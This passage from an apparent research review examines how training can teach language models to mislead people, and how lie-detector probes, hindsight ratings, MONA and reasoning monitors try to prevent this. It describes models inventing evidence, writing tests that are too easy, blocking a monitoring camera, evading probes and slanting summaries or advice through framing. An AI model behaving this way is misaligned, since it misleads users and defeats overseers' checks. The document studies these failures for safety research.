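The trained reading model invented evidence that seemed relevant, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The untrained model also made things up, but less convincingly. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the evaluator accepted the trained model's, which passed 26.8% of the full test set, and rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%. The evaluator accepted the worse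 program because it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues also tried a kind of probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. It did little better than guessing on their own programming model.

### A dispute over missing stories

The study's main claim is that ordinary training produces misleading behaviour without being designed to. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), the last of whom also worked on the study of user feedback, dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after examining the code. In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of them contained too little information to answer the question. The preference models never saw the passages. Training could therefore not reward correctness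 itself, only arguments that sounded good.

In the original set-up, accuracy stayed near 50%. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model with a context window long enough to hold them, and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing stories were entirely responsible for the reward hacking they had reproduced, in which reward rises while accuracy falls. Their own check doesn't quite support this. When they removed the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it didn't fall either, so something about the newer model or the reasoning must also have mattered. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human part. In the programming task, the software had shortened about a third of the problems,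 but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues reply to the critique in a version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that many companies still cut long texts in training, and that they withheld the passage from the preference model on purpose, to imitate a person with no time to check a long document. That is a reasonable thing to study, but the original paper did not mention it and presented the training as standard.

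The human results still hold as measurements of these particular models. The evaluators had the passages, and they accepted many more wrong answers from the models after training. But the critique undermines the claim that standard training with adequate information would have produced the same models.

The flawed version may be more informative about non-manipulative deference. A preference model that scores Ana's transcript is in much the same position as one that never sees the story. Both lack the fact that should determine the score, so training can only make the reply more convincing. Chandna and colleagues could repair the reading task by supplying the story, but no developer can supply how Ana would have answered the reply she never read.

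### Rating after the consequences

A developer could still delay Ana's rating until she knows more. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rating given right after a conversation is partly a prediction of how things will turn out, and that the assistant can influence that prediction. It proposes asking for the rating only after the evaluator has seen what happened next.

Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $\mathrm{EU}(s,z)$ the utility the user can expect from acting on that state of mind in that world. The rating straight after the conversation reflects the foresight value, and the later rating the hindsight value:

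$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\big].$$

The first average uses the user's beliefs $b$, which the assistant can make more optimistic. The second uses the probabilities $P^W$ from a separate world model that is not given the conversation, so exaggerating to the user raises only the first average. The world model may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant has no incentive to cause them.

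Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes cruel, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. In their main task, a chatbot helps a simulated customer choose among three products. Only the chatbot can see a table of features and prices. The customer talks to the chatbot, then buys a product or nothing. A larger model works out whether the purchase met the customer's requirement before the customer gives a verdict. The researchers built similar tasks for choosing restaurants and online courses, and collected 11,000 comparisons for each.

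True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if they bought something that failed their requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. When Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. The chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two products had one, when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility both rose, and the chatbot said that no product was suitable.

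They then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. A return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
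|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, participants were just as happy with the chatbot that misled them, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Among users of the misleading chatbot, immediate ratings showed no significant correlation with how well those users had actually done. This demonstrates better than the simulations do how little immediate approval can reveal, though it covers only ten shopping scenarios and a model with eight billion parameters.

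### When an influenced person still approves

In the shop experiment, the second rating comes quite close to an endorsed preference. The harm came from a false belief about a product, and the outcome exposed it. The researchers had also assigned the requirement, so the chatbot couldn't talk anyone out of wanting an 8K screen. A customer who found that the screen wasn't 8K had learned most of what they could have learned by reflecting.

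The participants who bought nothing are more like the people in the booking experiment, because they learned nothing new before their second rating. If the chatbot had steered one of them away from a product that would have suited them, they would have had no reason to lower their score. Liang and colleagues also describe oracle hindsight, a version of the method that gives the evaluator full information about the outcome. This could reveal a missed purchase in a shop with three products and a table of features. For Ana, the evaluator would need a simulation of the year she would have spent at home, including how her father would have been.

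A later rating also doesn't show whether a good outcome came about through manipulation. In the formula for hindsight value, the user's actions still depend on $z$, so the assistant can still earn reward by influencing what people do, as long as the result is good by the standard in use. If Ana loves the new city and rates the assistant 5 out of 5, her rating is useful evidence about the move but much weaker evidence that the decision was hers. For her preference to count as endorsed, she must also know how the reply steered her, and she can't learn that from the outcome. The assistant told her nothing false, so no later fact will contradict what it said.

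The experiment also leaves open whose standard should apply. The requirement stayed fixed throughout the shopping task, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the assistant changes what people want. Judging the assistant by Ana's original wishes would treat those wishes as permanent, but asking the real Ana a year later would reward the assistant for changing her standards, which is how final reward went wrong for Bob.

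Later approval can therefore be seen as another detector, with the person's later self as the judge. Suppose the assistant has two ways to get people to move. One makes the new job sound better than it is, and 70% of those it sways object once they have started work. The other persuades people that they had always been the kind of person who leaves, and only 10% of those it sways ever object. The payoffs used earlier for lies and detectors break even at a detection rate of one third, so training on later approval would suppress the exaggeration and reward the second approach. Waiting longer would help only if people eventually saw through the second approach, and the influence most likely to survive training is the kind people don't see through.

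## Experiments that train with lie detectors reading the model's internals

Users and judges can miss manipulation because they see only what the model wrote and what happened afterwards. A developer can also examine the model's internal state. If that state differs when the model writes something false, a detector that reads it could catch lies that no reader notices.

### How a probe enters training

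A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens. At each layer of the network it computes a long list of numbers for each token, known as activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list, $h$, and outputs a probability. The usual linear version is

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(w^\top h + b)\big)}.$$

To find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, a developer runs the model over replies that somebody has labelled truthful or deceptive, records the activations, and fits the formula to the labels. The developer then chooses a cut-off score above which the probe flags a reply as deceptive. A lower cut-off catches more lies but also flags more honest replies.

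There are several ways to use a probe in training:

- The developer can run it over a fixed collection of replies and let its alarms change which replies the annotators prefer.
- The developer can subtract its score from the reward for each reply that the model writes during training.
- The developer can make its score part of the function that training minimises and trace how every weight in the model affects it. Training can then lower the score by changing the activations, even if the text stays the same.

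### A probe in the labelling step

Cundy and Gleave use the probe during labelling. They imagine a developer with cheap annotators, who can't spot lies and prefer them to the truth, and expensive annotators, who can spot them. The expensive annotators label a small sample of replies, the developer fits a probe to that sample, and the probe determines which of the remaining replies the expensive annotators will review.

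To simulate this, the researchers had language models write 65,000 examples. Each contains background information for an assistant, a question from a user, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, a log records that a glitch made an app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the glitch, and the deceptive one denies that anything went wrong. A reply counts as deceptive only if the background directly contradicts it.

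The experiment then ran as follows.

1. The researchers fitted a linear probe to 5% of the pairs, using the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
2. They ran the probe over another 90% of the pairs and gave each reply a value: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.
3. They turned these values into simulated choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. An undetected lie beats the truth in 73% of comparisons, and a detected lie does so in 12%. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, but its own formula and values give 12%.)
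4. They trained the model on the choices and tested it on the remaining 5% of the examples, with GPT-4o judging whether each new reply was deceptive.

The probe that set the labels read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained. The trained model could therefore affect the labels only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is on-policy, meaning the model learns from replies it writes itself. The model writes eight replies to each prompt, a preference model scores them, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is off-policy. It trains only on existing pairs of replies, without a preference model, and raises the probability of the chosen reply in each pair relative to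 the rejected one.

With GRPO, the outcome depended sharply on the detector. Once its true positive rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%, more than 85% of the model's replies were deceptive, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of them. With stronger detectors the model was largely honest. DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates, and deception rose only gradually as the detector got worse. Three of the trained models illustrate the difference:

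| Algorithm | True positive rate of the detector | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The Llama model gave deceptive replies 22% of the time before this training, so two of the three ended up more honest than the original model.

Deception also depended on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the researchers raised $\beta$. When they lowered it below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, changing $\beta$ made much less difference.

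Those two detectors differ only in their cut-off. The researchers got the 68% rate by allowing false alarms on 0.1% of honest replies, and the 91% rate by allowing them on 1%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of honest replies. A developer who uses a strict cut-off to save reviewers' time may therefore lower the detection rate into the range where GRPO teaches the model to evade the detector.

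Having an annotator review every flagged reply is expensive, so Cundy and Gleave also tried giving flagged replies a value of −1 without review. At a true positive rate of 80%, this would save 48,600 reviews. In preliminary runs it worked about as well as the main method, but deception rose again when the true positive rate went above 90%. This is probably because many honest replies were then flagged and penalized too, which gave the preference model extra information about what triggers the detector.

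Many of the evasive models' lies scored below the detector's cut-off but far above honest replies. A developer could have caught these lies by lowering the cut-off and accepting more false alarms. But someone would have to look for the shift in scores, because lies below the cut-off don't trigger an alarm.

These results come from one synthetic dataset with simulated annotators. The probe's training examples and the test questions also came from the same source, which probably made the probe more accurate than it would be in deployment. Models with one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

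### Why the threshold was not one third

For these payoffs, the break-even formula from the earlier section predicts that lying has a higher expected reward than telling the truth only when the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. The models began lying at detection rates more than twice that high. With the detector that caught 57% of lies, the average reward for a lie in the dataset was $0.43 \times 2 - 0.57 = 0.29$, compared with 1 for the truth, yet the trained model lied in 93% of its replies.

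The labels explain a little of the gap. The preference model saw only choices between replies, not the values behind them. Suppose it couldn't tell the lies that the detector catches from those it misses. It would then have to give all lies the same score, and that score would depend on how often lies win. At a detection rate of $d$, they win a share of

$$0.73\,(1-d) + 0.12\,d,$$

which exceeds one half when $d$ is below about 38%. So using choices instead of values moves the predicted threshold from 33% to 38%, still far short of 70%.

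Most of the gap seems to come from applying the formula to the average lie instead of the kind that earns the most reward. If the preference model learns to recognise lies the detector misses, GRPO reinforces them whenever one appears among the eight replies. By the end of training, the detector catches almost none of the model's lies, well below one third, so the formula holds for the lies the model ends up telling. The 57% figure is for the lies in the original dataset.

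This explanation leaves a puzzle, because even a 95% detector misses some lies, and those score 2. If the scores were correct, the best policy at the study's usual $\beta$ of 0.1 would multiply the odds of an undetected lie against the truth by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A fully optimised model would then lie almost all the time, even if it had started with one such lie in a thousand replies. The models trained against strong detectors may have stayed honest because the preference model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common.

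Cundy and Gleave tested this by giving GRPO a preference model that had learned the values directly, which takes fewer examples. The switch to honesty then came at a detection rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary preference model. The ordinary threshold is only approximate, since they elsewhere put it at 70 to 75%. The preference model that learned the values directly recognised about 55% of the undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of all lies, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Between those two detection rates, deception fell from about 90% to 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest change in recognition explains the whole drop, and nobody has yet explained the rest.

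DPO follows the average preference across comparisons more closely. At a detection rate of 82%, lies win about 23% of the comparisons, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its replies. DPO training never scored the model's own replies, so the model could learn that people often prefer the truth but not how to evade the detector.

A study without a lie detector helps show when a simple comparison of rewards can predict whether a model stays honest. In one task from *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), the model judges whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" always earns a reward of $b$, even if the program is faulty, so the model can bluff without risk. Answering "buggy" earns $r$, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. If a share $p$ of such attempts succeed before training, honesty should survive GRPO when $pr > b$. Across seven conditions,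 no run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. In two of the conditions, however, models also stayed honest somewhat below the threshold.

Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to the models getting better at honest attempts during training, which raised $p$. When they instead rewarded honest attempts at random, at the original success rate, every run below the threshold collapsed into bluffing. Bluffs are always rewarded in their task, so only honest attempts can become more successful, whereas in Cundy and Gleave's task the truth always has the same value and only lying can improve. This would explain why Bottman and Oblomkov's models were more honest than the formula predicted and Cundy and Gleave's were less honest. In both cases, training changed a probability that the researchers had measured beforehand.

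### Putting the probe in the reward

In Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, the probe reads the preference model instead of the assistant. It gives each reply $t$ a sycophancy score $S(t)$, and the combined reward is

$$\hat R(t) = R(t) - \lambda S(t),$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward. The researchers chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward across replies to the same prompt. A language model then wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. To measure sycophancy, they took the share of poems on which the feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem, and subtracted the share on which it became more positive when the user claimed to dislike it. Choosing from more candidates by the ordinary reward widened this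 gap, and choosing by the combined reward narrowed it.

This is encouraging, but the assistant's weights never changed. Picking the best of 32 ordinary replies gives a model much less opportunity to evade a probe than thousands of training steps do.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model using probes that rewarded it for retracting or correcting false claims. The probes read a frozen copy of the starting model, so the model in training couldn't change the activations they used. The full system, which also corrected mistakes as it wrote and chose the best of 32 attempted corrections, produced 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Prasad and colleagues think the model found it easier to learn the behaviour than to evade the probes, and they warn that further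 training might change this.

The riskiest method is to train directly through the probe's score, because a model can then change its activations without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this for harmful requests. When the researchers kept the probes fixed, the probes soon stopped flagging anything, but the models still complied with many requests. When they updated the probes after every step, compliance fell substantially, though some replies became garbled.

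The same study used updated probes to make a 14-billion-parameter model more honest. On prompts that press the model to contradict a belief it has stated, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 1, depending on the probe's design, and its replies stayed coherent. A newly fitted probe could still distinguish lies from honest replies almost perfectly. So training against a probe doesn't necessarily teach a model to hide its lies, at least at this scale and with this amount of training.

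Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain that a probe can fail because training moves the information to a different direction in the activations, removes it from the layer, or leaves it in a form that no linear probe can read. In most of their settings, a refitted linear probe found the information again. The original probe also stayed largely reliable as long as training used its score only as a reward and didn't calculate how the weights affected that score. When they repeated the experiment on harmful requests, a fixed probe reading a frozen copy of the model reduced harm more than the updated probes did for the same loss of usefulness. Protecting what the probe reads may therefore matter more than updating the probe.

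A probe that flags nothing after training is weak evidence of good behaviour until someone has fitted a new probe. Fitting a new one is easy for lies, because the developer can use labelled examples again.

### The labels a manipulation probe would need

Cundy and Gleave's definition of deception doesn't cover Ana's case. The steering reply doesn't contradict the facts, so it would count as truthful and have the same value as the flat reply. If the annotators liked it better, training would favour it. A model could therefore pass every test in their study and still call staying "the comfortable option". It might even steer users more often, as the booking assistant did when it learned to talk users out of their trips after its judge vetoed lies.

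The natural remedy is a probe for manipulation, but fitting one requires labelled examples. An annotator can label a lie by comparing the reply with the log. Labelling was harder for Prasad and colleagues, who used a language model to search the web for each claim, but the answers could be found there. Labelling manipulation would require knowing what Ana would have said to the flat reply, which no log or website records.

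Sycophancy is easier to test for because it concerns how the model's reply depends on the person, and a developer can run the model as often as necessary. Papadatos and Freedman could give the model the same poem with and without the user's opinion and compare the results. A similar test for manipulation would have to show how the person's choice depends on the reply, but nobody can have Ana make the same choice afresh after a different reply.

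A developer could try to get labels in other ways.

- Annotators could mark replies that seem manipulative to them. The probe would then learn what annotators notice, and any measured detection rate would leave out the manipulation that they had missed.
- Researchers could write a list of forbidden tactics. This works for tactics on the list, but the judge in the booking experiment shows what happens to the others.
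- Randomised trials could measure how each reply changes people's choices. Cundy and Gleave got a usable, though weaker, probe from about 300 labelled examples. If labelling each one took a trial with 2,000 people, as in the earlier example of the two job-offer replies, the developer would need 600,000 participants. The labels would also record influence of every kind, so the rent figure might score as badly as the slanted phrase.

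The annotators' labels are a particular problem because the break-even calculation depends on the detection rate for the best-rewarded kind of manipulation. If annotators like a reply because they don't notice how it manipulates them, they will also label it harmless. The developer would then overestimate the detection rate for the kind of manipulation that training is most likely to reinforce.

### Generalising from clear cases

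The best reply to this objection is that a probe may not need labels for the hard cases. Annotators agree well enough about invented deadlines, threats and deliberate guilt-tripping. If a model represents subtler tactics in a similar way, a probe trained on these blatant examples could detect the phrase in Ana's reply even if no annotator had labelled one like it. The developer would still need some labelled subtle cases to test the probe, but a test set can be much smaller than a training set, so trials with people might be affordable.

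Some evidence suggests that this kind of generalisation occurs for lies. The honesty experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fitted its probes to lies that the model had been told to tell, and the trained model also became more honest when it was under pressure but had not been told to lie. Cundy and Gleave's probe still flagged one false reply after they translated it into Russian, and it also flagged a rhyming version of it.

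Other work suggests that a probe can be accurate without measuring what it is named for. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a general deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer about Boeing from a model whose instructions favoured protecting the company. Probes for narrower kinds of deception did better on some of these cases, but developers can build them only for kinds that somebody has already identified.

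In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could tell apart models with different instructions even when the inserted reply made no claim, and so contained no lie to detect. On a model's own replies, such probes didn't rank actual lies consistently. A manipulation probe might have the same fault. If researchers fit it to models told to manipulate people, it may learn to recognise that instruction, which nobody gave Ana's assistant.

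All of this evidence concerns falsehood. None of these experiments fitted a probe to blatant manipulation and then tested it on steering that uses only true statements. A probe trained on one kind of lie seems more likely to detect another kind of lie than a slanted arrangement of facts, because a model could track whether its statements are true without representing anything unusual about Ana's reply.

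### Reading the model's expectation of its effect

A probe could instead look for the model's own prediction of how a reply will affect someone. If the assistant represents that Ana is likely to stay after the flat reply and likely to go after the steering one, a developer could read an estimate of the missing answer from the model.

The closest evidence is in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), which applied linear probes to conversations in which one party tries to persuade another. The probes detected the persuasion strategy, the personality of the person being persuaded, and the point at which the attempt succeeded or failed. This suggests that language models represent something about persuasion as it happens. But locating a change of mind in a conversation is easier than predicting one before the person has answered, and the study leaves manipulation to future work.

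Bottman and Oblomkov found a slightly more hopeful result in one of their tasks, where a probe fitted before training could still read the correct answer from a model that had learned to bluff nearly every time. Training that changes what a model writes doesn't always erase what it represents, so a model's estimate of Ana's reaction might survive training on approval.

An assistant that uses "the comfortable option" out of habit might have no such estimate for a probe to find. If it has one, the estimate could be wrong. It would also cover both the rent figure and the slanted phrase, as the labels from randomised trials do.

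Fel and colleagues suggest a more selective way to use such a representation, which is to penalise a model's decisions for relying on it without penalising the model for having it. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, they made training on preference pairs depend less on whether a reply was sycophantic. This reduced sycophancy without changing the preference data, and the models kept their general abilities. In Ana's case, the assistant could still predict which words will sway her but would have no reason to choose them for that effect, much as Farquhar and colleagues' objective removes the reward for influence that runs through the person.

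To impose the penalty, a developer first has to find the direction in the activations that corresponds to manipulation. Fel and colleagues usually find a direction by comparing the average activations for examples with and without the unwanted property. Such examples are easy to write for sycophancy, but for manipulation the developer would have to separate replies that manipulate people from replies that persuade them honestly.

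## Experiments that reward steps and reasoning instead of outcomes

Judges, probes and later ratings are all ways to detect manipulation after the assistant has written it. Process supervision instead bases reward on an overseer's judgment of the steps that lead to a result, and gives the result itself less weight or none. The overseer can approve each action before anyone sees its consequences, or a monitor can score the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Which of these is used matters for Ana, because the assistant's messages affect her and its private reasoning doesn't.

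### Approval before the consequences

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the approval of actions in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where a model gets high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. A step ends when the model receives a reward or a response it can react to, so in a chat each message is a step.

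Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it. In state $s_i$, it favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for one step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Short-sighted training sets $\gamma$ to zero, so only $r(s_i, a)$ remains. But training of that kind gives an agent no reason to prepare for anything, so MONA adds an approval term and maximises

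$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn actions that pay off much later, as long as the overseer can see why they would.

Suppose Ana mentions the job offer a few minutes before she asks for advice. The assistant can ask what matters most to her, or it can remark that she has always been someone who moves on. The remark seems a little odd at the time, but once she has accepted it she will be more pleased with advice to go. With invented scores, the choice looks like this:

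| First message | Score for that message | Score for the advice that follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what matters to her | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Says she has always been someone who moves on | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Ordinary training compares 12 with 15 and reinforces the remark. MONA compares 7 with 6 and reinforces the question.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define an agent as having an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. When a MONA agent chooses action $a_i$, it has this incentive for the current state $s_i$ and the current rewards $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but not for any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has it for the current and all later states and rewards, up to step $T$. For an assistant, the later states include what Ana will want next week. The proof follows almost directly from a causal diagram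 of the training, since later rewards don't enter the MONA objective.

The theorem concerns which behavior training rewards, but a model can also pick up habits in other ways. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with an acquired "character" may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

### Tests that are too easy

In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash helps set the standard by which it will be judged. It receives a programming task in ordinary English and works in two steps.

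1. It writes ten test cases, each with an input and the right output. Another model scores them from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but ignores whether they cover the problem well.
2. It writes a program and earns a score from 0 to 1 according to how many of its own tests the program passes.

Suppose the task is to write a program that checks whether a number is prime. The model could write ten correct tests that use only non-prime numbers, such as 4, 6 and 8. A program that always answers "no" would pass all ten, and the model would earn about 2 in total. Varied tests would have earned the same 1 for the first step, but a program that passed seven of the ten would have earned only 0.7 for the second.

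Under ordinary training, the model learned this kind of trick and wrote tests that all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs. The researchers scored both models in the same way and trained each kind ten times. The only difference was whether the program's score also counted towards the tests. Both kinds of model came across the trick during training, so MONA didn't avoid it merely by failing to find it.

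The set-up is somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, to leave room for improvement during training. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried. MONA also did not prevent one single-step trick in this task. The model could still write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output.

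### Blocking the camera

One experiment tested longer plans in a small grid, where an agent is supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can put both blocks into the hole. The agent earns 1 for each block and loses 0.01 for each step, so blocking the camera earns more than the intended behavior as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

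An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but a MONA agent didn't. The MONA agent's approval was based on how valuable each position would be to an agent doing the job properly. The researchers added random noise to these values to imitate a less reliable overseer. The more noise they added, the less consistently the short-sighted agent finished the job. They could compensate by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead and using approval only for what came after. Even with a lot of noise, at least one planning horizon gave good performance without cheating.

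This result is less reassuring for Ana than it looks. Random errors are as likely to favour the flat reply as the steering one, so they tend to cancel out over many conversations. But an overseer who finds the steering reply more helpful makes the same error every time, so training reinforces that error as if it were a preference.

### An adviser who learned to slant the facts

In the remaining experiment, Gemini rewrites invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects each one after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the decision scored as correct, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

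With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's score collapsed, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality even though its summaries never mentioned it. MONA models scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect them.

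The summaries conveyed the fact through what they emphasized. One applicant, a teacher, earns $61,468 a year, spends $61,113 and wants to borrow $5,000. In this data, being Welsh meant the loan should go ahead, and when she was Welsh the summary presented her finances as healthy. When the researchers made her English, the summary gave the same figures but focused on how little she had left over. Ana's assistant does nearly the same thing when it puts the salary first and her father last.

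The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it in the tone of the summary. They suggest the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training. So the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to pass on a conclusion through framing that a monitor misses, but weak evidence that penalties from a monitor cause this.

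A variation on this experiment comes closest to manipulation followed by deference. The researchers kept the short-sighted training but changed how they calculated approval for the summary. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and scored the summary by whether that decision was correct. Hacking came back, and the model being trained learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would unknowingly act on nationality. The copy, which never learned to cooperate, was in Ana's position because it made the decision itself but was steered by the summary.

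### What the approval may depend on

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, never on its outcome. They rank six ways to produce this approval, from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
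| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The overseer must see why the action helps |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, does the same | The predictor may approve a hack that the overseer doesn't understand |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent gains by nudging the overseer |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Much the same incentives as ordinary training |
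| The agent finishes the task in reality | Identical to ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. An assistant that gives advice should avoid the fourth. When Ana asks whether to take the job, she finishes the task herself, because she decides and then lives with the decision. Any approval that depends on what she does after reading the reply gives the assistant a reason to influence her actions.

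Farquhar and colleagues say that this rule conflicts with the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues proposed. They accept that hindsight can reduce sycophancy but think it allows longer hacks. A later rating exposes exaggeration about the job, which a rating given in advance misses, but it also rewards the assistant for keeping Ana content with her choice. For future systems much more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues prefer approval in advance, with other methods to catch deception within a single step. That seems reasonable for agents that run long projects, where a hack can develop over many steps. It is less convincing for advice, where most of the influence may fit into one message.

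### One message is enough

MONA helps with deference by removing one incentive to manipulate, even when the overseer wouldn't recognise the manipulation. No detector in the earlier experiments could do that. If the overseer approves a reply before Ana answers it, and nothing she later decides counts towards that reply, the assistant gets the same reward whether she goes or stays. It therefore has no incentive to prepare her over several conversations for a decision that would be easy to carry out or that she would rate highly.

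But the assistant still has to please the overseer with the reply itself. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a rater think an action will turn out well. They also say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because telling people what they want to hear takes only one step. If the steering reply scores 2 and the flat reply scores 1, MONA reinforces the steering reply, just as ordinary training does.

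If Ana gives the approval, the reply can win her over before she rates it. Another rater, who isn't deciding about their own life, may be harder to sway, but they still have to predict how "the comfortable option" will affect Ana, whom they have never met. They could follow a simpler rule and approve replies that give the facts evenly and ask what she thinks. This would probably remove much of the crude steering, but a skilled writer can slant a text that contains every relevant fact, as happened in the loan summaries.

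Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, and too small for an agent to do unacceptable harm in a single step. A developer could break an agent's work on a power station into single commands. But Ana reads whole messages, and splitting a message into sentences for the overseer would hide the order of the facts, which is what makes the message manipulative.

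The same limit applies when a developer trains against a detector. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that discovers it can make money by emailing ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no incentive to do this, because the money arrives in a later step and compression doesn't make the plan look better to an overseer. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, however, the lie, the annotator's approval and the detector's penalty all belonged to the same reply, so short-sighted training would leave the incentive to evade the detector unchanged.

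MONA also reduces performance. Almost by definition, a MONA agent earns less measured reward than an ordinary one, and some of the strategies it fails to learn would have been good. The researchers give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players thought it was a blunder until later play showed that it was brilliant, so an overseer approving moves one at a time probably wouldn't have encouraged it. Because people can still notice and correct most reward hacking, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend training current systems with MONA. They recommend more monitoring first, and present the method as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow.

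Ana's assistant might lose less from this kind of training than a Go program would, because most people wouldn't want an adviser whose long-range plan for influencing them was too clever for anybody else to understand. A tutor or therapist would lose more, because they sometimes have to say things whose value appears only weeks later.

### Scoring the written reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it. If the assistant writes that it will mention Ana's father last so that she doesn't dwell on him, the monitor has evidence that is missing from the conversation transcript. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw this as a promising way to supervise agents. They had found that longer reinforcement learning led agents to more complex hacks that were harder to detect, and people reviewing the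 agents' behaviour by hand were unlikely to keep up.

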